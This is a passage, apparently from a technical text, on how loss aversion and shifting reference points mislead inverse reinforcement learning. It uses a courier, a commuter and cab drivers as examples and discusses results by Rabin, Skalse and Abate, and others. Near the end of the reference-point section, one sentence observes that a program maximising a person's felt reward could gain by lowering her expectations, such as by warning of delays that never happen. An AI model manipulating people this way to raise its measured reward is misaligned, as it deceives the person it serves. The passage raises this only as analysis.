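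If we write y for exp(100a), this becomes y + 1/y² = 2, which rearranges to (y − 1)(y² − y − 1) = 0. The solution y = 1 gives a = 0 and a flat curve, so money would be worth nothing to her. The only other positive solution is the golden ratio, 1.618, which gives a = ln(1.618)/100, or about 0.0048.

For an even chance of losing L or winning G, this curve predicts that she accepts if exp(aL) + exp(−aG) is less than 2. The second term shrinks as the prize grows but stays positive. Once exp(aL) reaches 2, at a loss of about $144, the curve therefore predicts that she refuses the bet however large the prize, whereas the real courier would risk $1,000 to win $2,001 at the same odds.

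| Possible loss | Prize at which the courier is indifferent | Prize at which the fitted curve makes her indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | $10.51 |
| $50 | $100 | $66 |
| $100 | $200 | $200 |
| $120 | $240 | $316 |
| $140 | $280 | $677 |
| $150 | $300 | no prize is enough |

The curve fits her choices at the stakes the learner observed, but it understates her aversion to risk at smaller stakes and overstates it at larger ones. A program that used this curve to invest her money would take small bets she dislikes and turn down large ones she would welcome.

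The stakes also determine how cautious she appears. If the learner had instead watched her hesitate over losing $10 or winning $20, its estimate of a would have been ten times as large, and it would predict that she refuses any even bet with a possible loss above $14.40. In general, the cut-off is 1.44 times the loss in the bet the learner used. If the data include bets of many sizes, no single value of a fits them all, and the estimate is a compromise that depends on the mix of sizes.

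### Rabin's calibration theorem

A different curve would not solve the problem if it were still a concave function of total wealth, meaning that each further dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Rabin's theorem shows that anyone with such a curve who refuses small bets at every level of wealth would also refuse large ones, whatever the prize.

The proof is short enough to sketch. Take someone who refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 at every level of wealth. Her refusal at wealth w means that

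u(w + 11) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 10)

The 11 dollars above wealth level w are worth no more to her in total than the 10 dollars below it, so on average a dollar above w is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar below. Each additional dollar is worth less to her as she gets richer, so a dollar at w + 11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at w − 10. The same holds at every level of wealth, so each extra $21 cuts the value of another dollar by at least one eleventh.

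A fall at that rate limits how much any prize can be worth to her. Suppose a dollar at her present wealth is worth 1 unit. The first $21 she wins is worth at most 21 units, the next $21 at most 21 × 10/11, and so on, so the total never exceeds 231 however much she wins. The first $21 she loses is worth at least 21 units, the next $21 at least 23.1, and the first eight such losses, or $168, at least 240 in total. Since 240 is more than 231, she must refuse an even chance of losing $168 or winning any sum, however large. Rabin's tighter bounds reduce the $168 to $100.

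The courier easily satisfies the condition, since she will not risk $10 for any prize below $20, whether she were richer or poorer. Any concave utility of wealth that reproduces these refusals therefore predicts that she turns down large bets she would in fact take. In a companion chapter, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, Rabin nonetheless accepts that curvature probably explains much of people's dislike of large financial risks, because a dollar matters more to someone who is poor.

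#### Do people refuse the bet at every level of wealth?

Rabin presented the theorem as assuming nothing about utility except concavity. Gelman (2005), a statistician, replied in a blog post that the important assumption is that people refuse the small bet across a wide range of wealth. Someone who refuses it today might accept it if she were $50,000 richer, and then the value of a dollar would not have to keep falling.

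Rabin's result also holds when someone refuses the small bet only over a limited range of wealth. Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, quote one of his calculations, in which a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any wealth up to $300,000. With $290,000, she would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $20,000 or winning $160 billion. But they object that experimenters can hardly give one person every level of wealth up to $300,000. Experimenters could compare richer and poorer people, but they may also differ in their attitudes to risk.

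Cox and others later ran experiments on the question, described in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017). They asked 41 German students to choose between a certain sum and an even chance of ending up €100 below it or €110 above it. Most chose the certain sum at all six levels tested, from €3,000 to €110,000. Two groups of students in India showed the same pattern with smaller bets in rupees. The experimenters could afford such large sums because they arranged with a casino to pay them out with only a small probability. The sums were possible prizes, not money the students already had, but the two are equivalent in a theory where only final wealth matters. This is good evidence that Rabin's assumption is realistic over a wide range.

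#### Utility of income

Cox and Sadiraj's main objection is that the theorem applies only if people score their total wealth. If people instead score income, meaning the change that a bet would bring, a refusal at one level of wealth implies nothing about the value of a dollar at another, and the proof fails. Cox and Sadiraj constructed concave functions of income to show this. In one example, a person with an uncertain outside income averaging $10,000 refuses to risk $100 for $110 but will risk $20,000 for a prize of $44,000. Because she still maximises a probability-weighted average, Cox and Sadiraj count her as an expected-utility maximiser, and they argue that loss aversion is also compatible with expected-utility theory.

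If the learner scores changes in wealth and allows a kink at zero, it can fit v exactly and predict whether the courier will take or refuse each bet. But it has still inferred v, not her straight-line reward. Bleichrodt and colleagues consider "utility of income" another name for reference dependence, because a person who scores changes no longer values an outcome by what she ends up with. On this view, the two sides mostly disagree about terminology.

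The refusals might instead come from underweighting the chance of winning. A person with straight-line utility of wealth will refuse to risk $10 to win $11 if she treats the 50% chance of winning as less than 10/21, or 47.6%. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this explanation on 77 students in Rotterdam, of whom 88% refused an even chance of winning €11 or losing €10. They then measured, for each student, the probability of winning at which the gain and the loss carried equal weight. This probability averaged 52%. When each student was offered the bet at his or her own probability, 87% still refused. The students' utility was close to a straight line and their λ was about 2, so they were much like the courier.

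A more direct test changed only the reference point. In one version, students would receive €11 and could then accept or decline the bet. In the other, they would receive €1 and could choose between a further €10 for certain and a gamble on €21 or nothing. The final amounts were identical, but only the first version contained a visible loss. The gamble was avoided by 78% of students in the first version and 62% in the second. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that reference dependence causes Rabin's paradox. The direct evidence for this is modest, because the gap is 16 percentage points in a small sample and most students avoided the gamble even when it involved no apparent loss. Bleichrodt and colleagues had expected some of this caution, because people tend to be pessimistic about their chances of winning when a gamble involves only gains.

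*Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* extends reasoning similar to Rabin's to many of the alternatives to expected utility, so dropping expected utility is not enough for a learner to avoid his argument.

### Rewards that add up over time

Most inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences of steps, each with its own reward. Suppose the courier applies her gain-loss function f to each step separately. If r is the true reward of a step, f(r) = r for gains and f(r) = 2r for losses. She then behaves exactly as a standard planner would if its reward were f(r).

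Write B(r) for the policy that the Boltzmann-rational model predicts from a reward r. The courier's actual policy is B(f(r)). The learner searches for a reward r̂ that satisfies

B(r̂) = B(f(r))

and r̂ = f(r) is a solution. Any other solution differs from it only in ways that leave the policy unchanged. The learner therefore recovers the distorted reward, which fits the courier's behaviour perfectly.

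The error shows up when someone combines the steps. Suppose a delivery earns the courier $3 and she pays a $2 toll on the way back. These steps are worth +3 and −2 to her, but the learner assigns them +3 and −4. Without discounting, it infers that she values the whole job at −1 and correctly predicts that she will usually refuse it. Then the delivery company starts paying the toll itself and deducting it from her fee, so she receives a single payment of $1 per job. The courier now sees only a gain, worth +1, and at β = 1 she accepts 73% of the jobs. The learner adds its old rewards for the fee and the toll, gets −1 again and predicts that she will accept 27%.

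This failure is entirely due to loss aversion. If the courier had weighed gains and losses equally, any reward that fitted her behaviour would have made the job worth +1 in total, and the prediction would still have been correct after the change in payment.

The learner's prediction depends on what it assigns rewards to. In this example, it assigned them to events, the fee and the toll. If it had assigned them to the net amount from each step, and had already seen her earn $1 in a single step, it would have correctly predicted that she would accept. But it would then need to know which amounts she combines before she judges them.

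The courier might even evaluate a whole shift at once, adding up the day's takings and doubling only an overall shortfall. The same $2 toll then lowers her valuation of the day by 2 points if she finishes well ahead and by 4 if she finishes well behind. No fixed reward for the toll can reproduce this difference. The learner would have to include her running total in each state's description, which few programmers would think to do unless they already suspected loss aversion.

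### Which distortions leave behaviour unchanged

A wrong reward is harmless if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proved that two reward functions rank policies identically in a given environment if and only if one can be turned into the other by three kinds of change.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. For example, scoring the courier's earnings in cents instead of dollars doesn't change which policy is best.

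*Potential shaping* moves reward between earlier and later steps. It assigns a number Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. If γ is 0.99, a $4.95 advance when the courier collects a parcel and a $5 deduction one step later, when she delivers it, cancel in present value, so they change nothing for a standard planner.

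*Redistribution over successor states* can change the rewards for an action's several possible results without changing their average. A standard planner is therefore indifferent between an even chance of gaining $200 or losing $100 and a certain gain of $50.

The kink in f multiplies losses by 2 and gains by 1, so it is not a uniform scaling. In general, no combination of the three transformations can produce it, because they all preserve the ranking of policies and the kink can reverse that ranking. For example, accepting the job with the toll is better than staying at home under the true reward (+1 against 0) but worse under the distorted reward (−1 against 0).

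The courier also cares about changes that a standard planner ignores. She counts the later $5 deduction double, so it does not cancel the $4.95 advance. She values an even chance of gaining $200 or losing $100 at zero, and a certain $50 at 50.

If every step is a gain, or every step is a loss, f only scales the rewards, which is harmless. But the standard model does not identify which steps are losses. Adding the same constant to the reward for every step is a form of potential shaping, so rewards of +3 and −2 are interchangeable with rewards of +5 and 0 if the task continues indefinitely. A loss-averse person would treat the two differently. Knowing that λ is 2 would not let the learner correct its inferred reward by halving the negative numbers, because it would also need to know where the person's zero lies.

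### How much error the standard model tolerates

Skalse and Abate used these results to work out which wrong assumptions about the planner a learner can tolerate. A learner that would succeed with the right planner also succeeds with a wrong one exactly when the person behaves as the assumed planner would for some reward equivalent to the true one. The courier doesn't meet this condition, because she behaves as the assumed planner would for f(r), which is not equivalent to r.

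How strict this condition is depends on what "equivalent" means. If the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong only about the value of β. If only the best policies have to be correct, the model works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and who, in each state, chooses the truly best actions most often.

The weaker condition separates the harmless case from the harmful ones. When the courier chooses between certain sums of money, she usually takes the largest, so the learner identifies the best option despite her loss aversion. When she decides whether to accept the job with the toll, she usually refuses, although accepting would be better by her true reward. By contrast, Skalse and Abate show that a learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification.

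#### From a yes-or-no answer to a distance

In these theorems, an inferred reward is either equivalent to the true one or not, so a tiny error counts the same as a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced this yes-or-no answer with a distance between 0 and 1. To calculate it, they remove the effects of potential shaping and redistribution from both rewards, scale them to the same length, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that optimising one reward will do little damage as measured by the other.

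For someone like the courier, the error is the distance between r and f(r). Suppose her λ is 2 and she faces two tasks. In the first, she repeatedly picks one of three certain options worth +3, 0 and −2. The learner infers +3, 0 and −4, and the distance is about 0.1. It is above zero because the two rewards rank some randomized policies differently. For example, tossing a coin between the best and worst options is better than taking 0 by the true reward but worse by the inferred one. In the second task, she only decides whether to accept jobs with the toll. The two rewards then rank her policies in opposite orders, so the distance is 1, the largest possible.

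The error also jumps rather than growing smoothly with λ. In the job with the toll, the inferred total is 3 − 2λ. The learner ranks every policy correctly while this total is positive, which holds for λ below 1.5. Above 1.5 the ranking reverses, and the distance jumps from 0 to 1. If the toll were $2.90 instead of $2, a λ of 1.04 would be enough to reverse the ranking. Loss aversion is most damaging where gains and losses nearly cancel, because even a slight bias then does as much harm as a strong one.

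Skalse and Abate prove a more general version of this problem. In the Boltzmann-rational model, and in any other where small changes in reward produce small changes in behaviour, some rewards that are nearly opposite in meaning lead to almost the same policy. The simplest example is a very weak preference and its reverse, since both make people choose almost at random. Excluding weak rewards does not help, because adding a large component that has no effect on behaviour can make a weak reward look strong. An arbitrarily small error in the observed choice probabilities can therefore lead the learner to a very wrong reward.

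Small errors in other assumptions can be just as harmful. Suppose a person discounts by 0.98 per step but the learner assumes 0.99. Consider a reward that gives her $9,900 when she enters a certain state and takes away $10,000 when she leaves it at the next step. At a discount factor of 0.99 the two amounts cancel, but at 0.98 she is $100 better off by entering. Larger sums would widen this gap without limit, so bringing the two discount factors closer together does not remove the problem.

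The same difficulty arises if the learner has the transition probabilities slightly wrong. This is relevant to prospect theory, in which a person may treat a one-in-a-thousand chance as if it were one in a hundred. She then acts as though she lived in an environment with different probabilities, which could mislead a learner even if she had no loss aversion.

#### Limits on transfer without any bias

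An inferred reward may fail to transfer even if the learner has the right planner. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that none of the standard models guarantees that the inferred reward will give the correct optimal policies once the transition probabilities change. In the worst case, the inferred reward ranks policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

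Their other 2024 paper illustrates why with a grid of squares. On a slippery floor, someone who tries to step right is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Two different rewards can have the same average for each action on this floor, so nobody's behaviour there could distinguish them. On a dry floor, moving right is better under one reward and moving left is better under the other.

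These theorems describe worst cases. A single pair of strange rewards can rule out a guarantee, yet a learner biased toward simple rewards may never select either. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards might remove many of the counterexamples, but the true reward must be among those that remain.

A learner with the wrong planner can infer the wrong reward even when the true reward is among its candidates. Suppose the learner considers only rewards of k points per dollar and sees only the courier's decisions about jobs with the separate toll. Her true reward, k = 1, is one of the candidates. Each job would leave her $1 better off, but she refuses 73% of them. The best-fitting value is k = −1, so the learner concludes that she wants to lose money.

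## What a learner infers when the reference point moves

The courier always judged outcomes from zero change. A commuter's reference point can move, because the route she takes today may become the one she compares others with next month. Suppose her true reward falls by 1 point for each dollar a trip costs and by 0.40 points for each minute it takes, so a minute is always worth $0.40 to her. When she chooses, though, she compares a trip's time and cost separately with those of her usual trip, and counts losses double on both (λ = 2), with no curvature. A standard learner could infer that a minute is worth $0.20 to her, or $0.80, depending on which choices are in its data.

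### Buying time and selling it

Offer her a faster trip at a higher price. Each minute saved is a gain of 0.40, and each extra dollar is a loss that counts as 2. The most she will pay per minute, p, satisfies

0.40 − 2p = 0, so p = $0.20

Now offer her money to take a slower trip. Each extra minute is a loss that counts as 2 × 0.40, and each dollar she receives is a gain that counts as 1. The least she will accept per minute, q, satisfies

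q − 2 × 0.40 = 0, so q = $0.80

Loss aversion for money halves what she will pay, and loss aversion for time doubles what she will accept, so the two prices differ by a factor of λ², or 4. The example simplifies a model in *Discrete choices and the trade-off between money and time* by De Borger and Fosgerau (2008), who found a gap of the same size in a survey of more than 2,000 people.

There are two other ways to ask about the value of a minute. She could choose between a faster trip and a cheaper one, both better than her usual trip, or between a slower trip and a dearer one, both worse. If w is the true value of a minute, and λₜ and λₘ are her loss aversion for time and money, the four prices are:

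| Choice | Price of a minute | With w = $0.40 and λ = 2 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a faster trip | w / λₘ | $0.20 |
| Accept money for a slower trip | λₜ · w | $0.80 |
| Save time or save money | w | $0.40 |
| Lose time or lose money | w · λₜ / λₘ | $0.40 |

A learner that knows only the first two prices can multiply them and take the square root, which gives their geometric mean:

√(p · q) = w · √(λₜ / λₘ)

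The geometric mean equals w if she is equally loss averse for time and money. In the example, it is √($0.20 × $0.80) = $0.40, while the ordinary average is $0.50. If λₜ were 3 instead of 2, she would demand $1.20 for a lost minute, and the geometric mean would overstate the minute's value at $0.49.

That calculation counts gains in full and magnifies only losses. De Borger and Fosgerau assume instead that people shrink gains by the same factor by which they magnify losses. The geometric mean then equals w even if λₜ and λₘ differ. Suppose gains count in full, a minute is worth $0.40, λₜ = 3 and λₘ = 2. The four prices are then $0.20, $1.20, $0.40 and $0.60. If gains shrink instead, the same prices imply that a minute is worth $0.49. Both assumptions fit all four prices exactly, so asking more questions of these kinds can't show which is right.

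The same two economists defend the symmetry assumption in a companion paper, *Hedonic preferences, symmetric loss aversion and the willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap* (2008). They imagine someone who makes a series of trades and resets her reference point after each one. If her weights are symmetric, she is certain to stop trading if she reaches the truly best outcome, and on average she ends up better off than she would with asymmetric weights. This shows that people would benefit from having symmetric weights, which is weak evidence that they do have them.

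The geometric mean also works only if the value functions for time and money have the same curvature. If sensitivity diminishes faster for money than for time, the price of a minute rises with the length of the time saving, and a learner could wrongly conclude that the person values each minute more when the saving is longer.

### Refusing to switch in both directions

The commuter can take route A or route B. Route B is 10 minutes faster and costs $3 more, so her true reward for it is 10 × 0.40 − 3 = 1 point higher.

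If A is her usual route, switching to B gains her 4 points of time and costs $3, which counts as 6. The total is −2, so she stays on A. If B is her usual route, going back to A saves her $3 but loses 4 points of time, which count as 8. The total is −5, so she stays on B.

With β = 1, she switches from A to B on 12% of occasions and from B to A on 0.7%. A Boltzmann-rational learner would infer that B is worth 2 points less than A if it saw only the choices from A, and 5 points more if it saw only the choices from B. No single reward for each route can fit both sets of choices.

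The reversal depends on her judging time and money separately. If she first worked out that B was better by 1 point overall and then asked whether that was a gain or a loss, she would choose B from either starting point. The reversal also depends on the price of a minute saved on route B, which is $0.30. That is more than the $0.20 she will pay to save a minute and less than the $0.80 she would demand to give one up. At any price between those two, she tends to stay with the route she starts from.

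Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe an experiment by Knetsch that found this pattern with pens. He gave some people five pens and others $4.50, then offered them a series of swaps between pens and money. From their answers he drew each group's average indifference curve, which joins the combinations of pens and money that people like equally. In standard theory, two such curves for the same preferences can never cross, but these did, because pens were worth more money to people who had started with pens. Knetsch had assigned people to the groups at random, so a difference in tastes is unlikely to explain the crossing.

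### Three ways to represent the context

A learner could pool the data from both starting points and fit a single reward. If half the observations come from each, the commuter chooses B 56% of the time, and the learner infers that B is better by 0.23 points, which is close to indifference. A more consistent commuter would look even more indifferent. At β = 5 she almost never leaves her usual route, so the pooled choices split almost evenly between A and B. The inferred reward also depends on the mix of data. If 90% of the observations come from mornings when A is her usual route, the learner infers that B is 1.3 points worse than A.

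Alternatively, the learner could fit a context-dependent reward, with one reward for when A is her usual route and another for when B is. This reproduces her choices perfectly, with B worth −2 in one context and +5 in the other.

The learner could also define one reward on the outcome and the reference point together:

R(trip | usual trip) = v(dollars saved) + v(0.40 × minutes saved)

Here v is her gain-loss function, and a negative saving is a loss. The learner could estimate the 0.40 and λ from her choices at a range of prices, assuming that gains count in full.

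The three approaches differ most when both options are new. Suppose the commuter changes jobs and must choose between routes C and D, where D is again 10 minutes faster and costs $3 more. If both routes are faster and cheaper than her old commute, she compares two sets of gains, and D scores 4 − 3 = 1 point higher. If both are slower and more expensive, she compares two sets of losses, which count double, so D scores 2 points higher. The table shows how often she takes the faster route and what each learner predicts if it scores trips by their minutes and dollars. A learner that had scored the old routes only by name couldn't predict anything about C and D.

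| Chance of choosing the faster route | A is usual | B is usual | Both routes new, both better than the old one | Both routes new, both worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter's actual choices | 12% | 99% | 73% | 88% |
| One pooled reward | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Separate rewards | 12% | 99% | 12% or 99% | 12% or 99% |
| Reward on outcome and reference point | 12% | 99% | 73% | 88% |

The pooled reward makes the same prediction in every context. The separate rewards fit the old contexts, but in a new one the learner has to reuse one of them, and neither predicts well there. Only the reward that includes the reference point transfers to the new context. *Reference Dependence Loss Aversion and Brand Choice* tested a model of this kind on real purchases, adding reference points to a standard model of how shoppers choose between brands and fitting it to supermarket scanner data. The model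 with reference points predicted later purchases better than the standard model did, and its estimates showed significant loss aversion.

#### Why the learner has to know the reference point

The last row of the table applies only if the learner has correctly identified the trip that the commuter compares C and D with. If her new colleagues have told her that everyone takes C, she may treat C as her usual route before she has driven it, and choose D only 12% of the time. If they have recommended D, she may choose it 99% of the time. Without information about what she heard, the learner can't choose between these predictions, even with a perfect estimate of λ.

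Hidden reference points also make past choices too easy to explain. Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, prove that if an analyst cannot predict the reference points precisely from the data, any record of purchases fits some reference-dependent utility function. Their proof assumes that each purchase was the reference point and weights losses so heavily that every affordable alternative looks worse. Similarly, a learner could explain any route the commuter takes by supposing that this route was her reference point.

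Blow and Crawford prove that knowing the reference points is still not enough, because preferences must also have constant sensitivity. This means that moving the reference point does not change how a person ranks the options, as long as the same things count as gains and the same things as losses. The commuter meets this condition because she trades a minute for $0.20 whenever she is gaining time and losing money, however long her usual trip is. Without such a restriction, only inconsistent choices made from exactly the same reference point can contradict the theory.

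These results describe what data could show if analysts assumed almost nothing about the form of people's preferences. Most applied work assumes a specific formula, which rules out many of the strange explanations, but the estimates may then depend as much on the formula as on the data. Blow and Crawford suggest this may have happened in Farber's well-known study of New York cab drivers. Farber treated the drivers' daily income targets as hidden quantities, and his estimates of them were unstable. Crawford and Meng later got stable estimates from the same data by basing the targets on drivers' average earnings and hours.

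The learner must also account for how fast the reference point moves. Suppose roadworks close route A for two weeks, and the commuter has to use B. When A reopens, she goes back to it 88% of the time if A is still her reference point, but 0.7% of the time if B has replaced it. If her reference point has moved halfway to B, to a trip 5 minutes faster and $1.50 more expensive than A, she goes back 18% of the time.

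Even a reward that predicts all of this correctly leaves open which reference point to use when judging whether a change was good for her. Moving from route A to B makes her 2 points worse off by the standards she holds on A, but 5 points better off by those she holds once she is used to B. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers treating a person's changing standards as part of the situation, and notes that it may be meaningful to evaluate a step by standards other than those she has when she takes it. A program that maximised the commuter's felt reward would also have an incentive to lower her standards. Kőszegi and Rabin prove for their own model that a person feels better about the same outcome if her reference point is worse. Warning the commuter of delays that never happen could therefore raise her felt reward without making her trip any faster.

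### Other reasons for staying put

A person can keep to her usual route for reasons unrelated to gains and losses, and some of these reasons fit the commuter's choices equally well.

The simplest alternative explanation is a fixed switching cost. Suppose B is really 1.5 points better than A, and any change of route takes 3.5 points of effort. Switching from A to B is then worth 1.5 − 3.5 = −2, and switching back is worth −1.5 − 3.5 = −5, the same totals that loss aversion produced. Larger differences between the routes would distinguish the two explanations. If B were 30 minutes faster and $9 more expensive, its advantage would grow to 4.5 points, which exceeds the switching cost, so she would usually switch. With loss aversion, the total would be 12 − 18 = −6, and she would be even less likely to switch than before.

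Another test is to make staying impossible, so that any switching cost applies to everyone. Tversky and Kahneman did this in a question that Kahneman and colleagues reproduce. People imagined that a training job was ending and that they had to choose between two new ones. Job A offered limited contact with others and a 20-minute commute, while job D was moderately sociable with a 60-minute commute. Among people told that the old job was isolated but only 10 minutes away, 70% chose job A. Among those told that it was very sociable but 80 minutes away, 33% did. People gave more weight to whatever they were about to lose. The choices were imaginary, but a switching cost cannot explain the difference between the two groups.

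Habit is harder to rule out in everyday data. A survey of Californian electricity customers by Hartman, Doane and Woo compared a group that had reliable power with a group that had frequent outages. In the first group, 60% ranked their existing service first, and only 6% preferred the other group's service at 30% lower rates. In the second group, 58% preferred what they had, and only 6% wanted the more reliable service at 30% higher rates. Kahneman and colleagues concede that the second group may have learned to cope with outages or come to enjoy candlelit dinners. Timing distinguishes habit from a moving reference point, because habits need repetition. Students who had only just received a mug already wanted much more for it than others would pay. Similarly, if the commuter resisted leaving a route assigned to her that morning, habit could not be the reason.

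When a person's wealth changes, a learner could mistake an ordinary reward for a moving reference point. If the commuter refused B in January, got a raise in March and refused to go back to A in June, the raise may have made a minute worth more to her. The learner could check by putting her back on A until it became her usual route. If the raise explained her choices, she would now pay for B, but if her reference point did, she would refuse B as she had in January. Wealth cannot explain the gap between sellers and choosers in the mug experiment, because the two groups were equally well off.

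Her tastes might also have changed, perhaps because she has come to hate driving. Putting her back on A would reveal this too, since she would now pay to leave it. To tell a change in taste from a change in wealth, the learner could check whether she also spends more on conveniences unrelated to driving. The learner could also ask people how much they like a thing, separately from whether they would part with it. Loewenstein and Kahneman gave pens to half of a class of 63 students and then offered everyone a choice between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of those who already had a pen, 56% chose the pen, compared with 24% of the rest. But when the students ranked the attractiveness of six possible gifts, those with pens did not rank pens any higher. Having a pen seems to have made them reluctant to give it up without making them like it more.

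### When the reference point follows expectations

If the commuter compares each trip with what she expected instead of with her usual route, her refusals may disappear. Suppose she decides on Sunday which route to take on Monday, and nothing about either route is uncertain. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, she then plans to take B, the route that is truly better, and her choice reveals her true preference. She would refuse B only if someone offered it to her unexpectedly.

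New expectations also take time to affect how people feel. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of someone who has long expected to receive $100 and learns five minutes beforehand that she won't. She believes the news immediately but still feels a loss. A learner that tracked only what people currently believe would have the wrong reference point.

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people's expectations are correct. Beggs (2015), in *Reference Points and Learning*, has people learn them from experience. Someone who expects e from an option and then gets x revises her expectation as follows:

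new e = e + α · v(x − e)

The step size α shrinks as she gains experience. Without loss aversion or curvature, the update rule is a standard one from psychology and computer science, and e settles at the average outcome. With λ = 2, a disappointment lowers her expectation twice as much as a pleasant surprise of the same size raises it, so e settles at a value worse than the average.

Take the motorway that needs 20 minutes on four mornings in five and 60 minutes on the fifth. Her expected time e stops changing when the weighted gains and losses balance:

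0.8 · (e − 20) = 2 × 0.2 · (60 − e)

The solution is 33.3 minutes, although the true average is 28. She therefore comes to prefer the back road, which always takes 30 minutes, even though the motorway is faster on average. Beggs proves that expectations settle in this way with probability 1, provided the steps shrink at a suitable rate. A similar result holds for sequences of decisions, in which each situation has its own expectation. The value of a situation is then its immediate reward plus a loss-averse estimate of what will follow.

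Once her expectations have settled, the commuter's preferences stay the same from week to week, so they show no sign of a moving reference point. A learner could explain them with an ordinary reward that subtracts one point for each minute and another 26.7 for each jam. The mistake would show only if traffic changed. Suppose jams increase to every second morning, and the alternative is now a road that always takes 50 minutes. Under the ordinary reward, the motorway counts as a 53.3-minute trip, so the learner predicts that she will avoid it. But she prefers the motorway, because her own expectation settles at 46.7 minutes and each jam disappoints her less now that she has come to expect jams.

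While she is still learning, her choices will shift even though her true reward does not. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best action shrinks to zero, it can work out which action is best by guessing whatever she did last, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that action is. If her choices instead converge to the Boltzmann-rational model, the observer can infer the sizes of the rewards from how often she takes each action. Both results require her to end up choosing according to her true reward. Beggs's commuter learns from every trip but still settles on the slower back road, so the observer would conclude that it is the best route.

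The effect of good or bad news depends on whether a person's reference point has adjusted to it. If the radio reports a jam and a commuter adjusts hers at once, a 60-minute trip is no longer a loss. Beggs notes that a worker whose reference point did not adjust might work less on good days, even though effort then pays more, because she had already reached the income she was used to. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory predicts that a cab driver who earns unexpectedly much in the morning is more likely to stop early, while one who expected a lucrative day is more likely to turn up and keep driving. The two drivers could have the same true reward, the same λ and the same takings by noon, so a learner would have to know what each expected that morning to predict which of them will go home.

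## Values estimated in one setting and tested in another

Economists have argued since the 1990s about whether New York's cab drivers go home early on good days. The argument began with *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock, Loewenstein and Thaler, 1997), which analysed three samples of drivers' hours and earnings. Cab drivers choose when to stop work. In these samples, their hourly earnings were correlated within days but not between days, so a busy morning suggested that the afternoon would be busy too, but didn't help predict the next day's earnings.

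A driver in that position earns the most for her time by working longer on good days and less on bad ones. If she earns $30 an hour on Monday and $20 on Tuesday, she makes $500 by working ten hours each day, and $520 by working twelve hours on Monday and eight on Tuesday. If she instead quits whenever she reaches $240, she works eight hours on Monday and twelve on Tuesday, and makes only $480 in the same 20 hours.

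Camerer and colleagues estimated the wage elasticity of hours, which is the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by 1%. The elasticity was significantly negative in two of the three samples and averaged about −1 for inexperienced drivers. A fixed income target produces an elasticity of exactly −1, because hours then equal the target divided by hourly earnings. They concluded that drivers, or at least inexperienced ones, take one day at a time and quit once they reach a loose daily target.

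### What an hour off is worth to a driver

A learner that watches a driver stop work can infer how much she values her free time, but its estimate depends on the target it assumes she has. For example, suppose a driver goes home with $250 when another hour would have earned her $30. She weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and treats any shortfall from her income target as a loss. If she also has a target for hours, each hour beyond it is a loss of free time and also counts double. She stops as soon as continuing is no longer worth it to her.

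| Assumed income target | Value of an hour off, with no hours target | Value of an hour off, if she has passed her hours target |
|---|---|---|
| None, or already passed | $30 | $15 |
| Exactly $250 | $30 to $60 | $15 to $30 |
| Well above $250 | $60 | $30 |

All these combinations explain why she stopped when she did, but they lead to different predictions if the cab company asks her to plan an extra hour into next month's shifts. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, a plan made without uncertainty follows ordinary utility, so she would accept any pay above $15 an hour under one set of assumptions and refuse anything below $60 under another.

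### Do drivers have income targets?

Farber objected in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2003) that one day's takings barely change what a driver can afford in the long run, so the decision to stop should depend much more on how long the driver has been working than on how much the driver has made. Ordinary preferences could produce a wage elasticity of −1 only if the driver's discount and interest rates were so high that each day's spending depended on that day's takings. In Farber's trip-by-trip data, hours strongly predicted stopping, while income predicted it weakly at best.

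Recording errors can also create a negative elasticity where none exists. If a driver makes $200 in ten hours every day, but her trip sheets show nine hours on one day and eleven on the next, she appears to earn $22.22 an hour on the short day and $18.18 on the long one. The calculated elasticity is then exactly −1. Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using other drivers' earnings on the same day to stand in for each driver's own.

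Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, reconciled the two sets of findings by applying their average-based targets for income and hours to Farber's data. On a day that starts well, a driver reaches her income target first and keeps working until she reaches her hours target, while on a slow day the order is reversed. Crawford and Meng separated the shifts by whether early earnings were above or below expectations, and found that hours predicted stopping on the good days and income on the bad ones. An analysis that pools both kinds of day can easily miss the effect of income.

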